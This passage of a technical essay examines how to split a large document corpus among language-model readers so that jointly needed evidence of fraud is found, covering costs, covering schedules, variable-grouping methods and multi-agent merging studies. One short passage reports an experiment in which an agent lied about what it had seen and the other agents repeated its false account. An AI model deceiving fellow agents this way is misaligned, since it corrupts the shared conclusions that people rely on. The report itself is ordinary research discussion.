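| 2 | 29 | 29 million | $232 | 5 | $40 |
| 3 | 307 | 307 million | $2,456 | 11 | $88 |
| 4 | 3,163 | 3.2 billion | $25,304 | 23 | $184 |
| 5 | 32,827 | 32.8 billion | $262,616 | 47 | $376 |

The model's output costs extra, at $40 per million tokens. A 1,000-token report on each cluster adds only $0.40 to a round, but 20,000 tokens of written reasoning per cluster would double the price of the round.

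In the two-cluster columns, finding a set of five costs about 1/700 as much with clusters of 500 documents as with clusters of 100, provided the model reads half a million tokens as well as it reads 100,000. Even if it noticed connections only a hundredth as often in the larger clusters, they would still cost less.

Language models relate each token to the others through self-attention, whose computation grows with the square of the input's length. But according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the company charges the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000 on most of its recent models, so a is 1 for the buyer.

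Some models instead charge a higher rate once a request passes a certain length. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, but if a request has more than 272,000, all of its input tokens are charged at twice that rate. Doubling the cluster size from 250 to 500 documents crosses that threshold, so the price of a cluster quadruples, as it would if a were 2. When two documents are needed together, the cost is nearly the same for both sizes, at $110 with the smaller clusters and $100 with the larger. When three are needed, the larger clusters reduce the cost from $470 to $220.

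Claude Haiku 5.5's price rises more steeply, from $0.10 to $0.50 per million tokens, for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens. A cluster of 100 documents would exceed that limit with any instructions added. Using eleven clusters instead of ten raises the number of rounds needed for three documents by about a fifth, but cuts the price per token by four fifths.

A cheap model can be better value even if it misses many connections. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, an eightieth of the price of Claude Fable 5.2, so searching for a set of four with Luna costs about $316. If both models' misses are independent from round to round, Luna is better value as long as it detects connections more than an eightieth as often as Fable.

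Planned schedules can also save money by reusing text. When several requests begin with the same text, Anthropic stores it and charges much less for reading it again, $0.20 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. Random clusters almost never begin with the same text. The schedule that covers all sets of three with 30 bundles consists of 4,060 clusters of three bundles each, and the investigator can order them so that most begin with two bundles the model has just read and only the third is charged at full price. This reduces the cost of the whole schedule from $3,248 to about $1,300, including a surcharge for storing text. Covering every set of three with certainty therefore costs roughly half as much as a 95% chance of covering a single set by random reshuffling.

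### The largest order within a budget

Solving R = m^(k-1) × ln(1/δ) for k gives the largest order that R rounds can reach:

k = 1 + ln(R / ln(1/δ)) / ln m, rounded down.

With ten clusters and 95% confidence, $1,000 buys 125 rounds of Claude Fable 5.2, for which the formula gives a maximum of 2.6 items. The investigator can therefore look for pairs but not for sets of three. A budget of $1 million buys 125,000 rounds and raises the maximum to 5.6. Each further item multiplies the budget by ten, so a thousand times as much money adds only three items. For the same reason, regrouping 200 times as often let Omidvar, Li and Yao capture only about two more variables.

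Lower prices have the same limited effect. At GPT-6 Luna's price, $1,000 buys 10,000 rounds, enough for sets of four. Larger clusters help more because they reduce m, the base of the power. With two clusters of 500 documents, the original 125 rounds are enough for sets of six.

### The number of combinations stays the same

On average, a given set of k items first shares a cluster after 1/p rounds. Each round puts m × C(s,k) sets in front of readers, and p is m × C(s,k) / C(n,k). The average number of sets put in front of readers by the time the right one appears is therefore

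m × C(s,k) × C(n,k) / (m × C(s,k)) = C(n,k).

The cluster size cancels out, so finding the three needed Norvale documents together takes an average of 166,167,000 checks of sets of three, whether there are two clusters or 300. Drawing three documents at random from the whole corpus, and replacing them before each new draw, would take the same number of checks on average. Checking the sets in random order without repeats would take half as many.

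Splitting therefore reduces the reading per combination without reducing the number of combinations put before readers. A cluster of 100 documents contains 161,700 sets of three, and reading those sets one at a time would take 485,100 document readings instead of 100. But this saving helps only if the reader can notice a significant combination without examining all the others. If each set of three took one second to consider, 166 million sets would take 46,000 hours, on top of about 17,000 hours of reading. In the cost formula, a reader who examines every combination has a = k, so the number of clusters no longer affects the cost.

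A reader can find the Norvale fraud without this by listing the names in each document and looking for repeats, which link the invoice to the register extract and the extract to the travel record. The work grows only slightly faster than the number of documents.

Other sets have no such links. Suppose a fraud consists of three ledger entries, in different documents, that add up to zero. No two of them look related. Instead of trying every set of three, a computer can take each pair, calculate the amount that would bring the total to zero, and look that amount up in a table. This takes about s² steps instead of s³, but only someone who already suspects this type of fraud would write the program.

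Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, study nearly the same problem for transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. In one task, the network must tell, for each number in a list, whether it and one other number add up to a multiple of a fixed number. In a second task, it must do the same with two other numbers. A single unit of self-attention can detect the pairs, but even a full layer of many units can't detect the sets of three unless its size grows considerably with the length of the list. This fits how self-attention compares tokens, which is two at a time. They conjecture that networks with many layers have the same limitation, but think that most practical problems can be broken down into pairs, as the Norvale fraud can.

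Experiments in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) also support this. On a version of the three-number task, networks with ordinary self-attention, even with more layers and training data, performed worse than two designs whose computation grows with the cube of the input's length.

A language model can make comparisons in many steps by writing out its reasoning or running programs, so a limit on one pass through the network doesn't determine what it can find. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested GPT-5 on questions whose answers depend on nearly all pairs of entries in a text of 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text directly. It scored between 58 and 76 when it could write programs that cut up the text and passed the pieces to other models, at a little over twice the cost per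 question. The task asks for a complete list of matching pairs, which is harder than noticing one suspicious pair. Still, having every entry in its context window was not enough for GPT-5 to answer these questions by reading the text directly.

If the investigator can narrow down the combinations in advance, checking them one at a time may take less reading than splitting at random. Random splits take 307,000 document readings to have a 95% chance of bringing one particular set of three together. The same amount of reading covers about 102,000 sets individually, so checking directly takes less reading if there are fewer candidate sets than that. Such a short list would have to exclude more than 99.9% of all sets of three while keeping the one that reveals the fraud.

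In *Some Pairs Problems*, Ullman and Ullman (2018) compare two ways of checking pairs of documents. Suppose there are 1,000 invoices and 1,000 travel records, and a reader can take 100 of each at a time. Covering all million possible pairs means reading every document ten times. Checking only the pairs on a list, one by one, takes less reading if the list has fewer than 10,000 pairs. They prove that for some lists, no method takes much less reading than the better of these two. Much better methods exist for other lists, such as the pairs of strings of zeros and ones that differ in one place.

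### Choosing k without knowing it

Full coverage at one order includes all lower orders. Any pair of documents belongs to some set of three, and a cluster that contains the three also contains the pair. A schedule that covers all sets of four therefore also covers every fraud of order 2 or 3.

Software testers rely on the same property. Faults may appear only when several settings have particular values at once, and testers can't try every configuration. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) describes lists of test runs in which every combination of values for any t settings occurs at least once. Such a list also covers every combination of values for fewer settings, but the tester has to choose t before constructing it.

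An investigator who plans a schedule must also choose k in advance. With random reshuffling, every round gives sets of all sizes a chance to share a cluster, so k affects only when to stop. Running enough rounds for one set size also greatly improves coverage of sets one item smaller. In the running example, 3,163 rounds give one set of four a 95% chance of sharing a cluster, and by then every set of three has almost certainly done so. Every pair has almost certainly shared a cluster after the 307 rounds needed for one set of three. The 32,827 rounds needed for one set of five give more than 95% confidence that every set of four has shared a cluster.

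With ten clusters, a fraud of order 4 has all its documents in one cluster once in 1,056 rounds on average, which at $8 a round comes to about $8,450. The corresponding figure is $81 for order 2, $822 for order 3 and $87,700 for order 5. With two clusters of 500 documents, the figure for order 5 is only about $130. These figures assume that readers never miss a fraud when they see its documents together, and they double if readers miss half. Another round is worth paying for only if the value of finding a fraud, multiplied by the probability that one exists, exceeds the figure for its order. Each round without a discovery lowers that probability, so a search that was worthwhile at first eventually stops being so.

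The investigator can also cover larger sets in some parts of the corpus than in others. *Fuzzy Adaptive Tuning of a Particle Swarm Optimization Algorithm* (2018) describes test plans of this kind, which cover larger combinations only among settings likely to interact strongly. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 documents concern payments to directors, and the investigator thinks a complicated fraud would probably lie entirely within them. Randomly splitting these 200 into two clusters of 100 covers every set of four among them, with 95% confidence, in 163 rounds. Each round uses 200,000 tokens, so the total is about 33 million tokens, or $261. Covering every set of five takes 403 rounds and costs $645. Covering every set of five across the whole corpus, using random splits into ten clusters, would cost nearly $2.9 million.

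## What changes when clusters follow content instead of chance?

Random splits and planned schedules are both made without regard to what the documents contain, although an investigator often has some idea of which ones belong together. If every document that names Norvale or its director goes to the same reader, that reader could have all three needed documents in the first round.

A simple model shows how much there is to gain. Suppose there is one right cluster for a jointly needed set, and each of its k items reaches that cluster with probability q, independently of the others. Then

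p ≈ q^k.

If a method puts each item in the right cluster with probability q = 0.5, and its errors are independent across items, all four items land there with probability 0.0625, compared with 0.001 for a random split into ten clusters. If the errors are also independent from round to round, 95% confidence takes 47 rounds instead of 2,995. Each additional item multiplies p by q, which halves it here, while a random split would divide it by 10. Even with q = 0.2, the probability for four items is 0.0016, still higher than for a random split.

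The formula leaves out the chance that all k items go to the same wrong cluster. If misplaced items spread evenly over the other clusters, this adds (m-1) × ((1-q)/(m-1))^k, which is less than 0.0001 in the example. The total is smallest when an item is equally likely to land in any cluster, as in a random split, where it equals (1/m)^(k-1). In this model, clustering by content therefore never makes the items less likely to share a cluster than splitting at random does.

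### When the needed documents look unrelated

The model assumes that all the needed items have the same right cluster, which is often false. Many programs group documents by similarity, so they would tend to put invoices with invoices and travel records with travel records. Suppose such a program sends each of the three Norvale documents to the cluster for its own type with probability 0.9, and otherwise to one of the other nine at random. The probability that all three share a cluster is then about 0.00034, roughly a thirtieth of the probability under a random split, because the program must misplace at least two of them. If the program never misplaces a document, the probability is zero.

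Repeating the clustering doesn't help, because the same program produces much the same clusters every time and so keeps separating the same documents. The figure of 47 rounds above is therefore too low. If every round produces the same clusters, the chance that the four items have ever shared one stays at 0.0625 however many rounds the investigator runs.

Some optimisation methods deliberately separate unlike variables. *The Geno-Synthetic Algorithm* (2026) groups variables by data type, so a whole-number setting and a decimal one can be in different groups even if they interact strongly. The algorithm accounts for their interaction by scoring complete solutions assembled from all the groups. These scores guide the search within each group, but readers of separate clusters have no such score to guide them.

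The investigator could instead spread each type of document evenly, so that every cluster gets a tenth of the invoices, a tenth of the register extracts and a tenth of the travel records. This is hardly worth the effort, because although it avoids the risk that grouping by type reduces the chance of the Norvale documents sharing a cluster to zero, it raises that chance only from 0.00973 under a random split to exactly 0.01.

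Shared names link the three documents, so grouping by them would work much better here. But the investigator has to guess that names are the right thing to group by. Chains of shared names can also run through a bank or a large supplier and link most of the corpus into one cluster, which is too much for one reader.

### Keeping some rounds random

An investigator who isn't sure whether a content-based method will work can mix its rounds with random ones. Let R_0 be the number of purely random rounds that would give confidence 1 - δ. If a fraction ε of all rounds is random, then R_0/ε rounds include R_0 random ones, which are enough to give that confidence whatever happens in the others. The mixed search therefore needs at most 1/ε times as many rounds as a purely random one.

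For the Norvale documents, R_0 is 307. If every second round is random, 614 rounds are enough even when the content-based rounds are useless. If the content-based rounds work, with q = 0.5 and independent errors in each round, 23 of them are enough, so the mixed search takes at most 46 rounds. Alternating therefore takes at most twice as many rounds as the better method alone, and the investigator doesn't need to know which method is better.

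The investigator can often use fewer rounds than this, because a method that always produces the same clusters is worth running only once, or a few times if readers miss things. Ten different content-based splits (by name, date, place, amount and so on) followed by 307 random ones take 317 rounds instead of 614. Replacing the random rounds with the 133 rounds of the geometric schedule would guarantee that every set of three shares a cluster at least once, whatever the content-based splits had missed.

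### Learning which variables belong together

For more than 15 years, optimisation researchers have compared random groups with groups based on content. Their algorithms can infer interactions between variables from the search's behaviour or from tests.

Omidvar and colleagues took the first approach in 2010 with delta grouping. Interacting variables in different groups tend to move only a little, because each limits how far the other can move. Delta grouping therefore measures how far each variable moved in the last step, sorts the variables by that distance and cuts the list into groups. They tested it on 20 functions of 1,000 variables, most of which had one, ten or twenty groups of 50 interacting variables.

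For functions with a single group, the best steps placed between 31 and 50 of its variables among the first 50 on the list, where a random order would place 2.5 on average. With ten or twenty groups, the best steps placed only 7 to 13 of a group's variables there. On four of those ten functions, at least five of a group's variables appeared together in only 7% to 11% of steps. A random order would do this in about 10% of steps, so delta grouping was no better than chance at finding groups on these four functions. Omidvar and colleagues compared such rates with 1 in 10,000, but that is the chance per step that five particular variables share a group, and any five of the group's 50 would count. Delta grouping probably did no better because sorting by one number can separate variables that interact from those that don't, but can't separate one interacting group from another.

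The algorithm with delta grouping still found better solutions than one with random grouping on 14 of the 20 functions. However, it also regrouped more often and varied its group sizes. On seven older functions, a version with both features but random groups did slightly better overall.

### Testing pairs of variables

Differential grouping tests for interactions directly. The algorithm changes one variable and records how much the function's value changes. It then changes a second variable and repeats the same change to the first. If the effect is different, the two variables interact. For example, in the function x² + xy + y², raising x from 0 to 1 adds 1 when y is 0 but adds 2 when y is 1, so x and y belong in the same group.

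Omidvar, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperative Co-Evolution With Differential Grouping for Large Scale Optimization*, tried this on the same 20 functions. Their method grouped the interacting variables perfectly on 13 of them but was very inaccurate on some of the others. Sun, Kirley and Halgamuge showed in *Extended Differential Grouping for Large Scale Global Optimization* (2015) that this happens because the method misses indirect interactions. In the function (x-y)² + (y-z)², x interacts with y and y with z, but the effect of changing x doesn't depend on z. Differential grouping puts x and y in a group, removes both from the list and leaves z by itself. It would treat the Norvale documents the same way, pairing the invoice with the register extract and leaving out the travel record.

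Their extended version fixes the problem by merging groups that overlap, but it usually takes about a million evaluations of the function, a third of the number allowed. *A Recursive Decomposition Method for Large Scale Continuous Optimization* (Sun, Kirley and Halgamuge, 2017) introduced a method that needs far fewer evaluations, fewer than 6n × log2(n) for n variables. It tests one variable against all the others at once. If it finds an interaction, it splits the others into halves and tests each half, continuing down to single variables. It then tests the resulting group against the remaining variables to find indirect links.

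| Function with 1,000 variables | Differential grouping | Extended version | Recursive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interactions (f1) | 1,001,000 evaluations | 1,001,000 | 3,000 |
| 20 groups, direct links (f14) | 100% correct, 21,000 | 100%, 953,960 | 100%, 20,500 |
| 20 groups, chains (f18) | 23%, 39,624 | 100%, 999,340 | 100%, 49,800 |
| One chain of all 1,000 (f20) | 28.7%, 155,430 | 100%, 1,001,000 | 100%, 50,800 |

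Using the wrong groups can be worse than knowing nothing about the groups. On f18, the average final value (lower is better) was 14.4 billion with differential grouping, which fixes its groups before the search begins. It was 3,320 with delta grouping, which keeps regrouping, and 1,410 with the correct groups. On f20, the extended version of differential grouping correctly put all 1,000 variables in one group, but the optimiser handled a group that large badly and reached 555,000. Delta grouping reached 1,180 by splitting variables that belong together. An investigator has the same problem when a correct cluster is too large for any reader to handle.

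The number of evaluations used to detect interactions matters too. Sun and colleagues ranked eight grouping methods by the solutions they led to on 35 functions, with 1 as the best rank. With one optimiser, the recursive method had an average rank of 2.0 and random grouping 4.7. Global differential grouping found nearly the same groups as the recursive method but usually used about 500,000 evaluations to do so, and its average rank was 4.9. With a second optimiser, random grouping did worse than all six methods that detect interactions, and delta grouping did worse still.

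Detection also depends on a threshold, because rounding errors can look like weak interactions. On three functions from a newer test set, the recursive method set the threshold badly. It missed interactions on two of them, and on the third it put all the variables in a single group, for an accuracy of 10%.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent results also depend on the budget and the problem. Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing CMA-ES with Learning-Based Cooperative Coevolution for Scalable Optimization*, trained a neural network to choose at each step between random groups and two kinds of groups based on the variables' variance, none of which requires tests for interactions. With 200,000 evaluations, the method beat each of four detection-based methods on 6 to 11 of 15 functions and lost on 3 to 5. One of those four typically used 128,000 evaluations for detection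 alone. With 3 million evaluations, the advantage shrank, and the detection-based methods overtook it on some functions. In a test with only 1,000 evaluations, which trained small neural networks to control simulated robots, the detection-based methods couldn't finish grouping.

Learned groups work far better when the variables form separate groups, but learning them wastes evaluations when they don't. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WCC*, gave every method 1.5 million evaluations, of which an improved version of differential grouping used 500,000 for detection. On a function with separate groups of interacting variables, it averaged 194,000 (lower is better), against 35 billion for the method of Guo and colleagues. On a function where all the variables interact, it averaged 63 trillion, against 38 million for Guo's method.

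Qiu and colleagues trained a system to switch between splitting the variables and searching all of them together. It did significantly better than improved differential grouping on 13 of the 15 functions. It split the variables less often on functions where they interact more.

*A Novel Method for Grouping Variables in Cooperative Coevolution* (Vakhnin and Sopov, 2018) combines learning with chance in another way. Its algorithm keeps the better-performing half of its random groups and reshuffles the rest, and on average it outperformed both random and differential grouping. The method works because a group of variables gets a score even when it isn't quite right. An investigator can't use the same method because an incomplete set of jointly needed evidence gives no such signal.

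Random groups can still work when better ones exist. *CocoRNA* (2026) divides the design of an RNA molecule among several AI agents. Random division gave worse results than division by position or by type of structure, but performance didn't collapse.

### Sets that no pair reveals

Similarity clustering and most methods for detecting interactions work with pairs. *A Novel Two-Phase Cooperative Co-evolution Framework for Large-Scale Global Optimization* (2025), for example, represents interactions as a graph in which each edge joins two variables. Pairwise links are enough for chains such as the Norvale documents, but some sets of evidence have no links between any two pieces.

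Two coin tosses give two digits, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A third digit is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. The possible results are 000, 011, 101 and 110, all equally likely. Any two of the digits take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 with probability 1/4 each, so one of them gives no information about the other. But the three digits always contain an even number of ones, a property called even parity, so any two determine the third.

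A program that measures how strongly pairs of digits are related would get zero for all three pairs, which gives no basis for putting the digits in the same cluster. More data wouldn't help, because no two of the digits are related. The three ledger entries that add up to zero are similar.

The program could test sets of three instead, but 1,000 items have 333 times as many triples as pairs. It would still miss parity among four digits, where any three are independent. In general, the program can detect a parity set of k items only by looking at all k together, which the clusters were supposed to make possible.

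Differential grouping would detect parity because it changes inputs and measures the effect on the output. Suppose a function of several binary digits is 1 when the number of ones is even and 0 otherwise. Changing the first digit from 0 to 1 lowers the function when all the other digits are 0, but raises it when the second digit is 1 and the rest are 0, so the test finds an interaction. An investigator can't use this method on a fraud, because they can't change one document and observe the effect on the fraud.

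Even experiments can miss an interaction among three variables. One example is the function x × y × z, with each variable between 0 and 1. Differential grouping starts with every variable at its lowest value, so when it tests x and y, z is 0 and the product stays at 0 whatever x and y are. The recursive method tests x against y and z together and finds an interaction. It then tests x against y alone and against z alone, finds none, and classifies all three variables as independent. Omidvar and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a test can fail if all its points lie in a region where the variables don't interact.

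*Loop-Extrusion Linkage* (2026) describes newer methods that also look for interactions among more than two variables. But a failed search is hard to recognise. *Agentic High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Hypothesis- and Evidence-Guided Search* (2026) scores how finely a test based on differential grouping breaks up a problem, and warns that a high score can mean missed interactions. Likewise, an investigator whose program finds no links between documents can't tell whether there are none or the program looked for the wrong kind. A random split puts three documents with no detected links in the same cluster as often as any other three, once in 103 rounds on average.

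## What happens when language models read split evidence and merge their findings?

Until now, a round has counted as a failure unless all the needed documents landed in the same cluster. In practice, each reader usually writes a summary, and someone reads the summaries together. That person can connect the three Norvale documents even if they went to three different readers. Each reader only has to mention the right detail: the director's inspection in Hamburg on 14 May, Renner's directorship or the trip to Lisbon.

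### A rough model of merging

The following model is a simplification and doesn't come from a published study. Suppose each needed item gets into its cluster's summary with probability w, independently of the others. Suppose also that anyone with all k items in view, in a cluster or in the summaries, notices the connection. A round then succeeds with probability

p + (1-p) × w^k,

where p is the chance of co-location. Merging contributes more than co-location once w^k exceeds roughly m^-(k-1). With ten clusters, this happens when w is above 0.32 for pairs, 0.22 for sets of three and 0.16 for sets of five.

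| k | Chance per round without merging | With w = 0.1 | With w = 0.3 | With w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.9% | 10.8% | 18.0% | 32.4% |
| 3 | 0.97% | 1.07% | 3.6% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 0.095% | 0.105% | 0.90% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.0091% | 0.0101% | 0.25% | 3.1% |

If w is 0.5 and summaries in different rounds succeed or fail independently, reaching a 95% chance of finding the Norvale fraud takes 21 rounds instead of 307. Merging ten summaries of 1,000 tokens each adds only 10,000 tokens of reading to a round of a million.

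Jointly needed items are likely to have a low w, because a reader who sees one without the others has no reason to mention it. The register extract is one routine document among a hundred. A 1,000-token summary that uses 50 tokens for each document it mentions has room for 20. If the reader chose those 20 at random, w would be 0.2, but readers choose documents that look important, so w is likely to be lower for the extract.

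Assuming independence can make the estimate too low or too high. A model told that the investigator cares about directors' travel will probably report the relevant details from all three documents, so the items survive together more often than w^k suggests. But if a model leaves out register extracts in every round, more rounds don't raise the chance that the items meet in the summaries, and the investigator has to wait for a split that puts all three documents in the same cluster.

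### Losses from splitting, merging and length

Xu and colleagues write the system's score, as a fraction of a perfect score, as a product of three factors, one for each way that dividing the reading can reduce accuracy. The first is the score an ideal merger could achieve with perfect reports of a fixed form, such as a limited length. The second is how close the actual merger comes to that ideal given the same perfect reports. The third is how much of the score remains when the readers' actual reports, with their mistakes and omissions, replace the perfect ones.

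They tested models from 2024 on six tasks with 128,000 tokens of text, cut into consecutive parts. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

| Task | Whole text | Parts of 1,000 tokens | Best part size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Finding the kth smallest or largest number | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Questions about a text, open answers | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
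| Questions about a text, multiple choice | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Summarising | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Identifying a masked character in a dialogue | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Only the last task, identifying a masked speaker, had worse results at every part size than with the whole text. It requires a model to follow how the characters deal with one another throughout the script. But the score was poor even with the whole text, so the task may have been too hard for these models. Very small parts also lowered performance on the two question-answering tasks and summarising, but larger parts gave better results than the whole text.

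The investigator should expect splitting to do less well than it did in these results. The models handled long inputs badly, which made the undivided text a weak baseline, and current models handle such lengths much better. The readers also knew what to look for, unlike the investigator's readers. Overlapping neighbouring parts by 1,000 tokens made little difference, as expected when the related passages are far apart.

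### Where conflicting figures disappear

In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) traced individual facts from source documents to the final report. They took 11 tasks in which AI agents review a company's documents and report on warning signs, and changed some figures so that documents contradicted each other. This produced 73 conflicts, each a jointly needed set of order 2 because neither figure looks wrong on its own.

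Three small models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) each did every task twice in each of three arrangements, with similar spending across arrangements. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent had to divide the documents among workers and rely on their reports. In the third, the lead could choose whether to delegate and could also read documents itself.

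| Arrangement | Some agent read each figure | Both figures reached the lead | Final report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Compulsory delegation | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |
| Optional delegation | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |

Workers read more than a single agent did, but their reports left out at least one figure from most of the conflicting pairs. When two different workers had read the two figures, the reports included both in 26.8% of cases. If each figure was reported independently, the chance w that a worker reported a figure it had read was about 0.52, the square root of 0.268. When one worker had read both figures, both were reported in 49.5% of cases, probably because seeing them together gave that worker a reason to report them.

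A conflict could also go unnoticed after both figures had reached the lead. The lead's final report flagged 72.2% of conflicts when one contributor had supplied both figures, but only 17.1% when they came from separate contributors. A worker who supplied both may already have pointed out the conflict, so the lead only had to repeat it. The 17.1% is imprecise because it is based on about 35 cases. Still, the assumption that whoever has all the items will notice the connection is clearly too optimistic for the merging step.

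Overall, with compulsory delegation, agents found 34.2% of the conflicts that one worker had read in full and 10.0% of those split between workers. The single agent found 22.5% of the first group and 18.9% of the second, so the split conflicts were only slightly harder to begin with. However, the agents' choices determined which conflicts were split, and a controlled test would assign the documents at random.

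With ten equal clusters, two given documents share a cluster about 10% of the time. At these rates, that contributes 0.1 × 34.2%, or 3.4 percentage points, to the chance of discovery. The documents are in different clusters the other 90% of the time, which contributes 0.9 × 10.0%, or 9 points. Nearly three quarters of discoveries would therefore come from merging, even though merging works badly, because the two documents are usually in different clusters. The Norvale documents would probably do worse, because a reviewer expects to report a revenue figure but not a director's flight to Lisbon.

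Optional delegation did best for all three models, but good merging can't explain this for the two GPT models. For each of these two, the workers' reports contained both figures in only one of 146 cases, so the lead must have found nearly all the conflicts by reading the documents itself.

### Agents that talk to each other

Agents can also discuss the evidence before deciding, which gives an omitted fact another chance to come up. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* with HiddenBench, 65 decision tasks based on an experimental design from social psychology. In each task, the facts that all agents know favour a wrong answer. Each agent also has facts the others lack, and the right answer becomes clear only when the group combines them.

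In one task, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, so North Hill looks like a poor choice. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire blocks the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the agents should send people to North Hill by the driveway.

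Across 15 models, accuracy after discussion was 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. People had the same difficulty on three of the tasks, where human groups scored 38.5% after discussion and people with full information scored 60.4%.

To find where the agents failed, Li and colleagues then made every agent disclose all its facts in the first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. So the agents could combine facts they had in front of them, and nearly all of the loss came from facts that nobody mentioned. In the model above, this loss enters through w. In a separate test on three tasks, merely asking agents to share everything raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 46.7%.

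Full disclosure is easy when each agent has only a few sentences of evidence, but with 100 documents per reader it would mean passing on the whole corpus. A procedure that shares less may therefore be more useful to the investigator. Li and colleagues ran two rounds in which each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason the leading answer might be wrong. The agents then weighed the evidence and voted. This brought GPT-4.1 to 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 72.7% on the 18 tasks. The procedure works because there is a leading answer to argue against, which an investigator who suspects nothing doesn't have.

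Larger groups also gained less from discussion. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. We would expect this if every agent's fact has to survive, because w^k shrinks as k grows. However, the tasks differed between group sizes, and most sizes had only five to seven tasks.

Newer models did better on a different kind of task. In their August 2026 study, Yan and colleagues used 120 stories in which characters move an object from place to place. None of the five agents saw every move, but in each story three of them had together seen enough to work out where the object ended up. The systems used GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. After three rounds of discussion, a majority of agents chose the right place in 72.5% of 360 runs, and most of the other runs ended without agreement.

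The agents in the stories knew they were looking for one object, every agent had to give testimony, and two agents had seen some of the same moves. All of these conditions raise w, so better models don't explain the whole difference from HiddenBench.

Merging also lets one bad report affect every agent. When an agent that had seen the last move lied about it, the share of runs with a correct majority fell to 14.2%. The others repeated the false account even after that agent had left the discussion. An investigator who relies on summaries therefore needs to check the original documents before acting on a connection, especially if some could be forged.

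A coordinator can improve a discussion by deciding who speaks and about what. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tracks how sure the agents are, how much they disagree and whether recent messages have added anything new. It calls on the agent that has spoken least to get new evidence, and the one that disagrees most to challenge the leading answer. On tasks like those in HiddenBench, with 12 models, this was more accurate than fixed turns or free discussion, and sometimes more accurate than giving every agent all the evidence.

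### Bringing chosen documents together with code

Follow-up questions can considerably raise the chance of finding all three documents. If the person merging the summaries sees the Norvale invoice and asks all the readers who runs Norvale, a reader can supply the register extract even if no summary mentioned it. Asking where Renner was on 14 May then brings up the travel record. Only the invoice has to appear in a summary, so the chance is closer to w than to w³, provided that someone thinks to ask.

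A model that can write programs can apply such questions to every invoice. In *Recursive Language Models*, the December 2025 paper in which GPT-5 did so badly at comparing pairs of entries by direct reading, Zhang and colleagues store the text outside the model's context window, as a variable in a programming environment. The model starts with little more than the text's length and a short extract. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts out passages, sends them to other model calls and stores the answers in more variables. A loop of a few lines can start thousands of calls, each with a different selection of passages.

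For the investigator's corpus, such a program could work in three steps:

1. It sends each document to a model, which fills in a form with the people, companies, dates and places it mentions.
2. Ordinary code links documents whose forms share a name.
3. The program puts the full text of each linked set into one prompt and asks whether anything is wrong.

If the documents have 1,000 tokens each, filling in the forms takes a million tokens of reading. If the names link 5,000 sets of three documents, checking all of them takes another 15 million. The total is 16 million tokens, compared with 307 million for random reshuffling at 95% confidence. No document has to move to a new cluster, because the program can copy any document into any prompt.

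The approach still depends on what the forms record, so a missing or differently spelled name breaks the link. But a form with the same fields for every document should preserve routine details much better than a summary of whatever seemed important. The greater weakness is that somebody has to choose the fields. Fields for names and dates would reveal the Norvale fraud, but not the three ledger entries that add up to zero.

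OOLONG-Pairs is the paper's set of 20 questions about pairs of entries. Zhang and colleagues tested several systems that could run code, which helps show what made the difference.

| System | Score on OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading the text directly | 0.1 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1, text in a file | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 writing programs that can't call other models | 43.9 |
| GPT-5 writing programs that call other models | 58.0 |
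| The same, where called models can call others in turn (three levels) | 76.0 |

Access to the text as a file was clearly not enough, because the entries have to be judged by their meaning, which keyword searches can only approximate. Once a program has called a model to label each entry, it can go through all the pairs without further reading. The quality of the programs matters too. A weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, scored 23.1 with calls to other models, and more levels didn't help, partly because its programs often contained errors.

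Later work has concentrated on training models to write such programs. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a small open model on OOLONG-Pairs texts of 8,000 tokens and tested it on texts of 32,000. The model's results on the longer texts improved in step with those on the shorter ones when it worked through programs, but not when it read the texts directly. This makes sense because the same program can label and compare 100 entries or 1,000.

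The same approach can give each passage to a full agent with its own tools instead of a single model call. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) reports a score of 81.4% for this method with GPT-5 on the synthetic part of OOLONG, the benchmark from which the pairs questions derive. An ordinary coding agent scored 71.8%, and a recursive language model scored 64.4%. The synthetic OOLONG questions require totals and comparisons over a whole text of up to 4 million tokens. They test whether a system reads every entry correctly, the first step in the investigator's program, but not whether it finds combinations.

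### How many documents do real questions need?

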